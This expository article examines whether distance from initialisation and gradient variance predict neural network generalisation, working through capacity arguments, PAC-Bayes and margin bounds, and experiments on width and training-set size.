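# Gradient variance and distance from initialisation as predictors of neural network generalisation

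## What a complexity measure is and what it should predict

Generalisation is how well a model performs on examples not used in its training. Neural networks generalise far better than older statistical theory would lead us to expect. To predict when a network will generalise well, researchers have proposed dozens of complexity measures, which are numbers computed from a trained network and its training data. One is the distance between the network's trained weights and their random initial values. Another is the variance of the loss gradient across training examples. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to test some 40 measures. Gradient variance at the end of training was a moderate predictor of generalisation, while the correlation for distance mostly had the opposite sign to the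 one expected.

### Training a network

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a score for each possible label. It computes these scores through a series of layers, which multiply and add using many adjustable numbers called weights. The weights of each layer form a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers. Before training, the software sets the weights at random, and these starting values are the network's initialisation. One common method, Xavier initialisation, draws each weight from a bell curve centred on zero, which is narrower for wider layers.

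A loss function turns the network's mistake on one example into a number. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the correct label high probability. The training loss is the average loss over all the training examples. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Moving the weights a small distance against the gradient therefore lowers the loss.

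Computing the gradient over the whole training set at every step is slow. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random sample, a minibatch, instead:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient over the minibatch

*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) gives 32 to 512 examples as the typical range for a minibatch. The learning rate sets the length of the step. The learning rate, the batch size, and the network's depth and width are all hyperparameters, which are settings that someone picks before training.

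### The generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is a network's error on new data minus its error on the training data. A network with 0% training error and 12% test error has a gap of 12 percentage points. A network with 20% training error and 22% test error has a gap of only 2 points, and it is the worse classifier. An untrained network that guesses at random has no gap at all. So the gap is informative mainly among networks that fit their training data about equally well, and Jiang and colleagues trained each of theirs until the training loss fell to a set threshold. (Some authors use the phrase differently. For Keskar and colleagues the "generalization gap" is the drop in test accuracy that comes from training with large batches instead of small ones.)

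### Why counting parameters fails

The number of weights is the obvious candidate for predicting the gap, but real networks are far too large for the theory behind it to be informative. Classical learning theory ties the gap to the capacity of a class of models, meaning how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels, and for neural networks capacity grows with the number of weights. The theory guarantees that if a class has low capacity and there is enough data, training error will probably be close to true error. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, point out that on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, 72 units in the first layer are already too many for this guarantee to be informative.

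Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that SGD can fit standard networks to random labels. This makes it hard to argue that the guarantee is merely pessimistic because SGD only reaches a small, well-behaved part of what the architecture can express. They replaced the training labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones and trained the networks with the hyperparameters unchanged. A version of the Inception architecture with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels and 9.78% test accuracy, which is roughly chance. On the true labels, the same architecture also reached 100% training accuracy, and its test accuracy was 85.75%.

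The gap was about 14 points with the true labels and 90 with random ones, although the architecture, number of weights and optimiser were the same. Any quantity that depends only on the architecture is therefore the same for both networks. Networks can fit random labels on large datasets too. On ImageNet, which has about a million images and a thousand categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of them. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels, test error rose steadily with the share corrupted.

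Regularisers, which practitioners add to training to discourage overfitting, did not explain the network's generalisation either. The Inception network scored 89.05% on the test set when trained with random cropping of the images and weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero. Without both, its accuracy fell by a little over three percentage points.

Parameter counts also predict the wrong direction of change in test error. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, stress that adding hidden units can lower test error even when training error can't fall any further. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, describe the wider pattern, known as double descent. As models grow, test error first falls, then rises until the model is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly.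 Beyond that size, test error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reproduces much of this behaviour with a polynomial of order 150 and a penalty that grows with the order of each term. The polynomial can fit pure noise, yet it fits a straight line when the data lie on one. On this view, generalisation depends on which solutions a flexible model favours among the many that fit the data. That seems right, and it explains most of what was puzzling about having many parameters. It doesn't establish which solutions SGD tends to find in a neural network, and a useful complexity measure would have to capture that tendency.

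### What a measure should do

A complexity measure assigns a number to a trained network, and the number should be larger when the generalisation gap is larger. Computing it may involve the training data but not held-out data. According to Neyshabur and colleagues, a good measure should be much higher for a network that has memorised random labels than for one that has learned true labels. It should also fall as a network gets wider, in cases where widening helps generalisation. When two training methods both reach zero training error, it should be lower for the network that generalises better.

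People make three different claims about complexity measures: that they bound the generalisation gap, correlate with it, or explain it.

**Bounding.** A generalisation bound is a theorem of the form

error on new data ≤ training error + C

where C is built from the complexity measure and the inequality holds with high probability over the draw of the training set. The theorem can be true and useless. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, call a bound vacuous if the error it allows is no better than that of guessing labels at random. With ten equally common classes, guessing is wrong 90% of the time, so a bound of 95% has no content. Dziugaite and Roy obtained some of the first nonvacuous bounds for networks with more weights than training examples. On a two-class version of MNIST their bounds on test error came to between 16%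 and 22%, where held-out data put the figure at around 3%. Wilson reports that nonvacuous bounds now exist for models with billions of parameters.

Gastpar and colleagues proved that when the training set is small relative to the capacity of the model class, no bound computed only from the training set and the trained network can be tight for every learning algorithm and every source of data. For a large share of algorithm and data pairings, any such estimate is off from the true error by roughly an eighth or more. A tight bound therefore needs some assumption about the algorithm or the data, and many published bounds make no such assumption.

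A measure that **correlates** with the generalisation gap should rank networks correctly, so that a network with a higher value has a larger gap. Even a vacuous bound can pass this test. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) notes that bounds of 300% and 500% reveal nothing about either network's error, but the network with the higher bound may well be the worse one. A correlation can also come from a common cause. If a researcher varies only the batch size and the measure and the gap rise together, the batch size may be driving both, with no link between the two.

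A measure explains generalisation only if the gap between training and test error is small *because* the measure is low. A bound can be true, and even accurate, without establishing this. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues give an example in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* using the support vector machine, a linear classifier that picks the shortest weight vector putting every training example on the correct side of the boundary by a fixed margin. When the data allow such a separation, the classifier's error is at most ρ‖w‖/n, up to logarithmic factors, where ρ is the radius of the data, ‖w‖ the length of the weight vector and n the number of examples. Doubling the weights after training doubles ‖w‖ but changes no predictions, so the error stays the same. The length of the trained vector is a by-product of the data and the training rule, and does not itself determine the error.

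A tight bound can mislead in a similar way. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, analysed one of the tightest bounds available, which is based on compressing the network. Most of the bound's value came from the compressed network's training error, which was large. The term meant to measure complexity hardly changed as the training set grew.

Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the classical theorems concern whole classes of models. They know of no theorem connecting a property of a single model, such as a small norm, to good generalisation. In their view, appeals to "simplicity" have taken the place of a theorem. Wilson would presumably disagree, since one of the bounds that Wilson relies on does apply to individual models. Its penalty on a model h is roughly √(log(1/P(h))/2n), where P is a weighting of all the candidate models. But the theorem holds for any weighting chosen without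 looking at the data, including one that favours convoluted functions. A good guarantee therefore depends on having placed weight on the right models beforehand. Whether a short distance from initialisation or low gradient variance picks out those models is an empirical question.

### Why not just use a test set?

Ten thousand held-out images are usually enough to estimate a classifier's error to within a percentage point, and no complexity measure comes close to that accuracy. A complexity measure is still worth having, first because it could help explain why a network generalises. A held-out set shows that the network generalises but gives little insight into the reason. Dziugaite and colleagues call the held-out estimate "essentially silent" when considered as a theory, because it depends on every detail of the particular weights and data. A good measure would make predictions about networks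 that nobody has trained yet.

A measure could also guide the design of training methods. If low values cause small generalisation gaps, one can add the measure to the loss so that SGD reduces it directly. If this fails, the result is hard to interpret. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues point out that SGD may already keep the measure low, in which case an explicit penalty adds nothing even if the measure matters. A measure could also help choose between models when labelled data are scarce, since each example held out for validation is one fewer to train on. An automated architecture search has to make this choice many times.

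A complexity measure used to choose between models only has to rank them correctly by how well they generalise, for the kinds of network being compared. But if it is used to change how networks train, there must be evidence that what it measures affects generalisation rather than merely correlating with it.

### Distance from initialisation and the two norms

The starting weights are random and contain nothing about the data, so everything a network has learned lies in the difference between its final and initial weights. Distance from initialisation is meant to measure complexity, on the idea that a network whose weights moved less has learned something simpler. Memorising arbitrary labels should therefore move the weights further, and Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, found that distance grows with the proportion of wrong labels.

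The difference between two weight matrices is itself a matrix, and a norm reduces it to a single number. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is the Euclidean length of the matrix when its entries are listed as one long vector. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A two-by-two matrix with 3 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has Frobenius norm √(9 + 16) = 5 and spectral norm 4.

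For large matrices, the spectral and Frobenius norms can differ greatly. The identity matrix with H rows leaves every vector unchanged, so its spectral norm is 1 for any H, while its Frobenius norm is √H. Nagarajan and Kolter show that random weights behave similarly. Under Xavier initialisation, the Frobenius norm of a hidden layer with H units grows like √H, while the spectral norm stays roughly constant. Any comparison between narrow and wide networks therefore depends on the choice of norm.

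### Gradient variance and sharpness

Gradient variance measures how much the gradients of individual training examples differ at a fixed setting of the weights. SGD averages these gradients, so when many of them point in similar directions they add up, and the step lowers the loss on all those examples together. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed this as the reason that networks generalise on real data. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, later described gradient descent as exploiting patterns that examples share and, where there are none, memorising the examples case by case. On this account, low variance suggests that the network has learned shared patterns. The link is loose, because variance depends on the length of the gradients as well as their direction, and a network that already fits its examples closely has short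 gradients whether it has learned shared patterns or memorised the examples.

Sharpness is an older alternative to both measures. It describes how fast the training loss rises when the final weights are perturbed, and a solution is flat if the loss rises slowly. Keskar and colleagues measured sharpness by searching a small box around the final weights for the highest loss they could find, then expressing the rise as a percentage of one plus the original loss. For a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10, training with batches of 256 gave a sharpness of about 9 and a test accuracy of 89.24%, while batches of a tenth of the dataset gave about 925 and 87.26%. They attribute the difference to the noisier gradients of small batches, which seem to push the weights out of sharp regions.

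Neyshabur and colleagues argue that flatness alone cannot guarantee a small generalisation gap and must be combined with a measure of the size of the weights. PAC-Bayes bounds combine the two. They bound the error of randomly perturbed weights, and the bound is lower when the network tolerates large perturbations and the perturbed weights stay close to a distribution chosen before seeing the data. Dziugaite and Roy centred that distribution on the random initialisation, so the bound depends directly on how far the weights have moved.

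## Distance from initialisation: definition and the argument for it

The distance from initialisation is the size of the difference between a network's final weights and its random initial weights, which must be saved before training. Some steps in the argument for expecting this distance to predict the generalisation gap are theorems, and others are only plausible.

### The formulas

Let Wᵢ be the trained weight matrix of layer i and Wᵢ⁰ the same matrix before training. The usual measure, in the form that Jiang and colleagues adopt, adds up the squared Frobenius norms (marked F) of the changes in all the layers:

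D² = Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ⁰‖F²

D is the straight-line distance between the initial and final weights, each written as one long vector. D and its square always rank networks in the same order. Nagarajan and Kolter also include the biases, which are constants that the units add to their inputs.

The spectral version replaces each Frobenius norm with a spectral norm (marked 2):

Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ⁰‖₂²

The plain parameter norm is the formula for D² with zeros in place of the initial weights, so it measures the squared distance from the origin:

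Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖F²

If training changes one layer of a two-layer network by a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 4, and the other by a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0, then D² is 25 + 1 = 26 and the spectral version is 16 + 1 = 17.

A fourth version takes account of the number of training examples, m. Jiang and colleagues scale the measures that come from generalisation bounds so that

error on new data ≤ training error + √(measure / m)

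Putting D² in this formula gives D/√m. A network at distance 10 from its initialisation scores 0.045 if it trained on 50,000 examples and 0.14 if it trained on 5,000. No theorem guarantees the inequality for D² alone, but dividing by √m is a reasonable way to compare networks trained on different amounts of data. The division doesn't change the ranking when all the networks trained on the same number of examples.

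### The capacity argument, step by step

The argument for distance is that a network that ends training close to its initialisation should generalise well. The initial weights contain no information about the data, and training ends in a limited region around them. A small region contains fewer distinct functions than a large one, so it has less capacity to fit arbitrary labels, and a class of functions with less capacity has a smaller generalisation gap.

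The argument requires a starting point that doesn't depend on the training data, and random weights meet this requirement by construction. If one could choose the reference point after training, one could choose the final weights, and the distance would be zero for every network, including one that had memorised random labels. Weights pretrained on other data are also a legitimate starting point, but weights pretrained on the same examples are not, because they already contain information from those examples.

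Whether training stays in a limited region is an empirical question. Nagarajan and Kolter make this region precise by defining the effective capacity, for a particular initialisation, training algorithm and source of data, as a set of weights in which training ends with high probability, whichever training set is drawn. The simplest approximation to that set is a ball around the initialisation, and in their experiments its radius did not have to grow much with the width of the network.

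*Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives a reason to expect this. In the limit of infinitely many hidden units, the random hidden layer already computes every feature the network could need, so training only has to choose among them by adjusting the output layer. The wider the network, the less its hidden weights need to change during training.

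However, the region is limited partly by when training is stopped. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, and once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can lower the loss further by scaling up its outputs. Neyshabur and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that this drives the weights towards infinity, so their norm mostly reflects how long the optimisation ran. The same is true of the distance from initialisation, because the initial weights are fixed. A fair comparison therefore needs a common stopping rule. For instance, Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks on MNIST until at least 99% of the examples had a margin of 10 or more, where the margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label.

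A theorem about networks within a distance of 10 from initialisation applies only if one chooses the radius of 10 before training, when nobody knows how far the weights will move. The standard remedy is to prove the theorem for a grid of radii, dividing the permitted probability of failure among them. This usually makes the final bound only slightly worse.

The claim that a smaller region holds fewer functions needs some care, because every ball contains infinitely many. One can instead count functions up to a tolerance ε, by asking how few functions suffice for every function in the region to lie within ε of one of them on the training inputs. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved an upper limit on the logarithm of this count. Suppose layer i has spectral norm at most sᵢ and lies within a distance bᵢ of some matrix fixed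 in advance. For common activation functions and a given set of inputs, the limit is then proportional, up to a logarithmic factor in the width, to

(s₁ × s₂ × … )² × [(b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + (b₂/s₂)^(2/3) + … ]³ / ε²

Halving every distance bᵢ cuts this to a quarter. But the spectral norms also matter. When layers stretch their inputs a lot, a small change in the weights causes a large change in the output, so two balls of the same radius can contain very different numbers of functions.

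An upper limit alone does not show that the radius matters, because the limit could be far too high. For two-layer networks, the radius does matter. In *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, Lei and Xie (2026) proved that the ball's Rademacher complexity grows at least in proportion to the radius, once the radius exceeds the length of the shortest initial weight vector of any hidden unit. Rademacher complexity is the average success of the ball's best-fitting function at matching random labels of +1 and −1. Their proof covers the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

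Deep networks are harder to analyse. Nagarajan and Kolter bounded the Rademacher complexity of deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, within a distance r of the initialisation. Their bound doesn't grow with width, except perhaps logarithmically, but it contains the factor (r + 1)ᵈ, where d is the number of layers. With five layers, going from a distance of 5 to a distance of 11 multiplies this factor by 32. They left open whether a similar result holds for nonlinear networks, and Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), still lists the question as open. If the answer is no, the ball of radius r around the initialisation is too crude a description of the solutions that training finds, which perhaps occupy a much smaller subspace inside it.

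The last step, from capacity to the generalisation gap, is also a theorem. With high probability, the error on new data is at most the training error (counting examples with small margins as errors), plus twice the Rademacher complexity, plus a small term that shrinks with the number of examples. This bound guarantees a small gap when capacity is low, but the gap can also be small when capacity is high. A network that has moved a distance of 20 can therefore generalise better than one that has moved 10 without contradicting any step above. Ranking networks by distance relies on the further expectation that smaller distances go with better generalisation. That expectation is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, and it seems the weakest part of the argument.

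### Why the reference point matters

Older bounds depend on the distance of the weights from the origin, which in wide networks mostly reflects the random initialisation. For example, a layer with n inputs and n outputs has n² weights. If their initial variance is 1/n, the layer's squared Frobenius norm is about n² × 1/n = n, and its norm is about √n. As n goes from 100 to 10,000, the norm at initialisation grows from about 10 to about 100, but the distance the weights move during training need not grow.

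Suppose that training moves one such layer by 5 and another by 10, in directions unrelated to their initial weights. With n = 100, their final norms are about 11.2 and 14.1. With n = 10,000, their final norms are about 100.1 and 100.5, which differ by less than half a percent even though one layer moved twice as far as the other.

Nagarajan and Kolter turned this into a formal objection to norms measured from the origin. An untrained network has a tiny generalisation gap whatever its width. But they proved that the product of its layers' squared Frobenius norms grows at least roughly as fast as the width to the power d − 2, where d is the number of layers. The measure therefore rises steeply with width even though the gap stays close to zero.

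Another network's initialisation would be no better as a reference point. Two independent random draws of the n-by-n layer lie about √(2n) apart, which is 14 for n = 100 and 141 for n = 10,000, so each network needs a ball centred on its own initialisation.

Symmetry is another reason to prefer the initialisation to the origin. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged, so many settings of the weights give the same function. A distribution centred on the origin treats these settings alike, whereas one centred on the initialisation can favour those nearby, which are the ones training is likely to reach. Nagarajan and Kolter credit Dziugaite and Roy with this argument.

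The initialisation isn't always a better reference point than zero. Weight decay pulls weights towards zero, which can increase their distance from initialisation even if the network learns nothing. Halving every initial weight in the layer with n = 10,000, for example, moves the layer by 50. The better reference point can also differ between layers. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues found that for the output layer of two-layer networks, the norm and the distance from initialisation are nearly the same. Their bound therefore uses the distance for the hidden layer and the norm for the output layer, as does Lei and Xie's.

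### Deriving the PAC-Bayes version

PAC-Bayes bounds turn the distance into an explicit penalty on the error of a network with noisy weights. Call the distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data P, and the one chosen after training Q. In the simplified form that Jiang and colleagues use, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m training examples:

average error on new data ≤ average training error + √[(KL + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1))]

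Both averages are over weights drawn from Q. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

Let P be a Gaussian centred on the initial weights w⁰ and Q a Gaussian centred on the final weights w, both with the same standard deviation σ for every weight. For two Gaussians over k weights, the general formula is

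KL = ½ [trace(Σ_P⁻¹ Σ_Q) + (w − w⁰)ᵀ Σ_P⁻¹ (w − w⁰) − k + ln(det Σ_P / det Σ_Q)]

where Σ_P and Σ_Q are the covariance matrices, here both equal to σ² times the identity. The trace is then k, which cancels the −k. The determinants are equal, so the logarithm is zero. Only the middle term survives:

KL = ‖w − w⁰‖² / (2σ²) = D² / (2σ²)

The complexity term no longer depends on the number of weights, so it is no larger for a network with a billion weights than for one with a thousand, provided that both have moved the same distance from initialisation and tolerate the same noise.

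Suppose there are 50,000 training examples, with σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. If the weights have moved a distance of 10, KL is 100/0.02 = 5,000. The term ln(m/δ) adds only about 15, so the penalty is √(5,015/99,998), or about 0.22. If P is instead centred on the origin and the final weights have norm 50, KL is 125,000 and the penalty is about 1.12. This second bound is vacuous because no error rate exceeds 1, although the network and its training error are the same. With ten equally common classes, even the bound centred on the initialisation becomes vacuous once the distance reaches about 40, because the penalty alone then matches the 0.9 error rate of random guessing.

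When KL is large, the penalty is close to D/(2σ√m), so it depends on the distance relative to the noise. This makes the effect of distance depend on sharpness. A larger σ lowers the penalty, but the bound also includes the training error of the noisy network, which rises quickly with noise in a sharp solution. Jiang and colleagues take σ to be the largest noise level at which the average training error stays at or below 0.1. Suppose this σ is 0.1 for a flat network and 0.01 for a sharp one. If both have moved a distance of 10, the penalty is 0.22 for the flat network and 2.2 for the sharp one.

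σ is part of P, so it can't be tuned after looking at the data. Jiang and colleagues get round this by searching fewer than 20,000 preset values and requiring the bound to hold for all of them at once. This adds ln(20,000), or about 10, to a numerator of 5,015, which barely changes the penalty.

Dziugaite and Roy optimised the bound directly. They started from weights that SGD had found and continued training to minimise the sum of the noisy network's training loss and the penalty, adjusting both the centre of Q and a separate noise level for each weight. Their nonvacuous bounds on MNIST therefore hold for the noisy networks that this extra training produced, not directly for the original SGD solution.

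A bound that covers every network in the ball at once is much more demanding. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) derives one from the same Gaussian construction. It assumes that perturbations of the weights up to a size τ have little effect on the network anywhere within a radius R of the initialisation. With d layers and a largest layer dimension of h, the penalty is

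4 √[(R² h ln(4dh)/τ² + ln(6m/δ)) / (m − 1)]

The factor h makes the penalty depend on width again. Independent noise of size σ on each entry of an h-by-h matrix has a spectral norm of the order of σ√h, so σ must be much smaller in a wide layer to keep that norm below τ. For five layers, h = 1,000 and 50,000 examples, the penalty is below 1 only if R is less than about 0.56τ, which is likely to be true of few trained networks.

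### The reference matrix in the margin bound

The spectrally normalised margin bound of Bartlett and colleagues also contains a distance, but it leaves the choice of reference open. Leaving out logarithmic factors and a small term for the probability of failure, it has the form

error on new data ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + ‖X‖ C / (γn)

where n is the number of examples, ‖X‖ the Frobenius norm of the matrix of inputs, and C the network's spectral complexity:

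C = (s₁ × s₂ × … ) × [(b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + (b₂/s₂)^(2/3) + … ]^(3/2)

This is the square root of the expression above that limited the number of functions, with ε removed and sᵢ and bᵢ now set to the trained network's actual values. The product of the spectral norms limits how much the network can amplify a change in its input. The bracket measures how far each layer lies from its reference matrix, relative to the layer's spectral norm. Dividing by the margin γ corrects for the scale of the outputs, because doubling the last layer's weights also doubles the margins.

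The bound holds for any reference matrices chosen without using the training data. For ResNets, where each block adds a correction to its own input, Bartlett and colleagues suggest the identity matrix, so the bound gets worse as the layers move away from passing their inputs on unchanged. For AlexNet, an older convolutional network, they consider zero good enough, which reduces the distance to a norm of the weights. The random initialisation is also a valid choice, and Jiang and colleagues tested a convolutional version of the bound with both the initialisation and the origin as references.

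Bartlett and colleagues define the distance bᵢ as the sum of the lengths of the changes in each unit's incoming weights. This sum can be far larger than the Frobenius distance. If a layer of 10,000 units moves a Frobenius distance of 5, spread evenly, each unit moves 0.05 and the sum is 500. They also prove a lower bound on the capacity of such networks, but it grows only with the product of the spectral norms, so it doesn't settle whether the distance factor is necessary or comes from the method of proof.

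### Bounds for individual hidden units

Neyshabur, Li and colleagues obtained a tighter bound for two-layer ReLU networks by treating each hidden unit separately. They define a unit's *unit capacity* as the distance its incoming weights have moved from initialisation, and its *unit impact* as the length of its outgoing weight vector. The network's complexity is then at most proportional to the sum over units of capacity times impact, plus a term for the initial weights. A unit whose incoming weights have moved far therefore adds little to the bound if its outgoing weights are small.

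This version requires fixing limits on every unit's capacity and impact before training. To cover all networks, Neyshabur, Li and colleagues took a union bound over possible limits. The result contains the product of two Frobenius norms, one for the hidden layer's movement and one for the output layer, plus an extra term of order √(h/m) for h hidden units and m examples. They suspected that the extra term was an artefact of their proof.

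Lei and Xie have now removed it. Their bound keeps the sum over individual units, and for a network with one output the main term is

Σⱼ |vⱼ| ‖wⱼ − wⱼ⁰‖

where vⱼ is the outgoing weight of hidden unit j and wⱼ its vector of incoming weights. Lei and Xie call this the path-norm of the distance from initialisation. It is never larger than the product of the Frobenius norms, and the bound depends on the width only logarithmically, apart from what enters through the weights themselves. It also holds for any activation function with a limited slope, not just ReLU.

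The table compares the three bounds for a hypothetical network with 10,000 hidden units and one output. Each outgoing weight is 0.01, so the output layer has norm 1. The hidden layer has moved a Frobenius distance of 5 from initialisation. The figures leave out constants, logarithms, terms for the initial weights, and a factor shared by all three bounds that depends on the inputs and the number of examples.

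| Bound | How it measures movement | All units move equally | One unit does all the moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and colleagues | Sum of the units' distances, times the output layer's spectral norm | 500 | 5 |
| Neyshabur, Li and colleagues | Frobenius distance times the output layer's Frobenius norm, plus a width term | 5 + 100 | 5 + 100 |
| Lei and Xie | Sum of each unit's distance times its outgoing weight | 5 | 0.05 |

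The hidden layer moves the same Frobenius distance in every case, but the figures range from 0.05 to 500. All three bounds multiply the distance by another factor, such as the outgoing weights or a spectral norm, and the PAC-Bayes penalty divides it by the noise the network tolerates. Studies that use D alone as a complexity measure omit these factors, so the theorems support this use of D only when the factors are similar across the networks being compared.

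Distance can also enter a proof without serving as a measure of complexity. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) analyses deep networks trained by gradient descent. Several of its intermediate results assume that every layer stays within a spectral distance R of its initial weights and that the width is at least of the order of R². Needing this condition for the analysis gives no reason to expect distance to rank the networks that satisfy it by how well they generalise.

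Lei and Xie computed their bound for networks trained on two tasks: telling the digit 1 from 7 in MNIST, with 13,007 training images, and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, with 10,000. The networks had from 64 hidden units up to 262,144 for MNIST and 131,072 for CIFAR-10, and the largest had more than 200 million weights. The bound stayed below 1 at every width, which was not true of any of the earlier bounds they computed. This is real progress for networks of this size, but guessing is wrong half the time on a two-class task, so a bound between 0.5 and 1 doesn't rule out a network that guesses. Training stopped once the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 passes through the MNIST images and 50 through those from CIFAR-10, so the weights had less time to move than in networks trained to fit every example.

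## How the distance changes with width, data and training time

When researchers vary a network's width or corrupt its training labels, the distance from initialisation changes in the direction that the capacity argument predicts. However, more training data and smaller batches usually move the weights further from initialisation while also tending to improve generalisation, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts.

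### Width

Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks with four hidden layers of equal width on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using batches of 64. When they minimised cross-entropy on MNIST and stopped every network at the same margin, the distance fell as width increased. They repeated the experiment with squared error, which a network can minimise without its weights growing forever. One MNIST version used a learning rate of 0.01 with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, and stopped at a loss of 0.001. Another used a learning rate of 1 without momentum. A CIFAR-10 version used a learning rate of 0.5 and stopped at a loss of 0.02. With squared error, the distance mostly stayed flat or fell as width increased, though it rose slightly and roughly logarithmically in some of the widest networks. The generalisation error also stayed flat or fell.

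Neyshabur, Li and colleagues found that distance fell more clearly with width in two-layer ReLU networks. They tested 13 sizes, from 8 to 32,768 hidden units, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They trained without weight decay and stopped when the cross-entropy reached 0.01 or after 1,000 passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, 128 hidden units were enough to fit every training example, but test error kept falling well beyond that size. The hidden layer's Frobenius norm fell at first and then rose with width, while its distance from initialisation fell. A typical hidden unit's trained weights were almost at right angles to its initial weights in small networks and almost parallel to them in large ones.

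The layer's distance is √h times the typical distance per unit, where h is the number of hidden units. If the layer's distance falls as h grows, each unit's distance must shrink faster than 1/√h, and the measured distances did. Going from 128 units to 32,768 multiplies √h by 16, so a typical unit in the wide network moved less than a sixteenth as far as one in the narrow network.

These results explain how a network can gain millions of weights without gaining capacity if distance limits capacity, but they don't show that it does. Nagarajan and Kolter found that the distance also stayed flat or fell with width when the labels were corrupt. A network can't generalise from random labels at any width, so a flat curve alone doesn't indicate good generalisation. In experiments by Neyshabur, Li and colleagues, wider networks also reached the target loss in fewer passes, and this shorter training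 may account for part of the fall in distance. Why SGD stays so close to the initialisation is unclear, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* still listed the question as open in 2021.

For networks with Xavier initialisation, Nagarajan and Kolter proved that the product of the layers' spectral norms is at most of the order of (c(1 + D))ᵈ, where D is the distance from initialisation, d is the number of layers and c hardly depends on width. Many generalisation bounds contain this product, so if the distance doesn't grow with width, this part of the bound doesn't either.

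### More training data

Test error falls as the training set grows, and a good complexity measure should fall with it. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether the distance from initialisation does. They trained networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on m examples from MNIST, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 1, and again stopped every network at the same margin. The test error fell as m^−0.43, but the distance grew at least as fast as m^0.4. At these rates, 16 times as much data cuts the error to about 30% and at least triples the distance. In their earlier experiments, with a batch size of 64, the exponent for the distance was between 0.25 and 0.4.

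Generalisation bounds divide D by √m, so if D grows as m^0.4, D/√m falls as m^−0.1. With 16 times as much data, D/√m falls by about a quarter, while the test error falls by 70%. For D/√m to fall as fast as the error, D could grow no faster than m^0.07.

The full bounds do worse because they multiply the distance by other quantities that grow with m. Nagarajan and Kolter computed the margin bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a related PAC-Bayes bound. Both multiply the layers' distances, taken relative to their spectral norms, by the product of those norms. This product grew in proportion to m, which outweighs the bounds' division by √m. The bounds as a whole grew at least as fast as m^0.68, mostly because of the spectral norms; the relative distance contributed only about m^0.18.

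An older bound based on parameter count falls as 1/√m, because the number of parameters doesn't depend on the data. Replacing the parameter count with norms was meant to tighten the bounds, but it made them scale worse with m.

The result depends on the training set-up. At widths of 128 and 2,000, the bounds grew even faster, as m^0.94 and m^0.79. With larger batches or a shallower network, the bounds fell, though much more slowly than the error. The table gives the fitted rates and, in brackets, the factor by which each quantity changes when the training set grows 16-fold.

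| Network trained on MNIST | Bounds | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, width 1,024, batch size 1 | m^0.68 (×6.6) | m^−0.43 (×0.30) |
| The same with batch size 32 | m^−0.23 (×0.53) | m^−0.44 (×0.30) |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | m^−0.066 (×0.83) | m^−0.35 (×0.38) |

The distance still grew, as about m^0.35, when Nagarajan and Kolter trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy, so the growth is not due to cross-entropy. Test error fell as m^−0.38 in the same setting. Choosing a larger margin γ doesn't stop the bounds from growing either. The median margin grew only as m^0.2, and the bounds calculated with it still grew as m^0.48. Using the median also weakens the bounds considerably, because half of the training examples then count as errors.

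### Why the √m may cancel

A linear classifier from the same paper shows that the weights can move further with every example while the test error stays tiny. Each input has two parts. The first is 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The second is random noise in N dimensions, with N much larger than m, and its squared length is about 32. Training adds y times each input to the weights, which start at zero.

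Random vectors in so many dimensions are almost at right angles, so the m noise vectors add up to a vector of length √(32m). The useful parts add up to 2mu, which has length 2√m. The distance from initialisation is therefore √(32m + 4m) = 6√m. Dividing by √m gives 6 for any number of examples.

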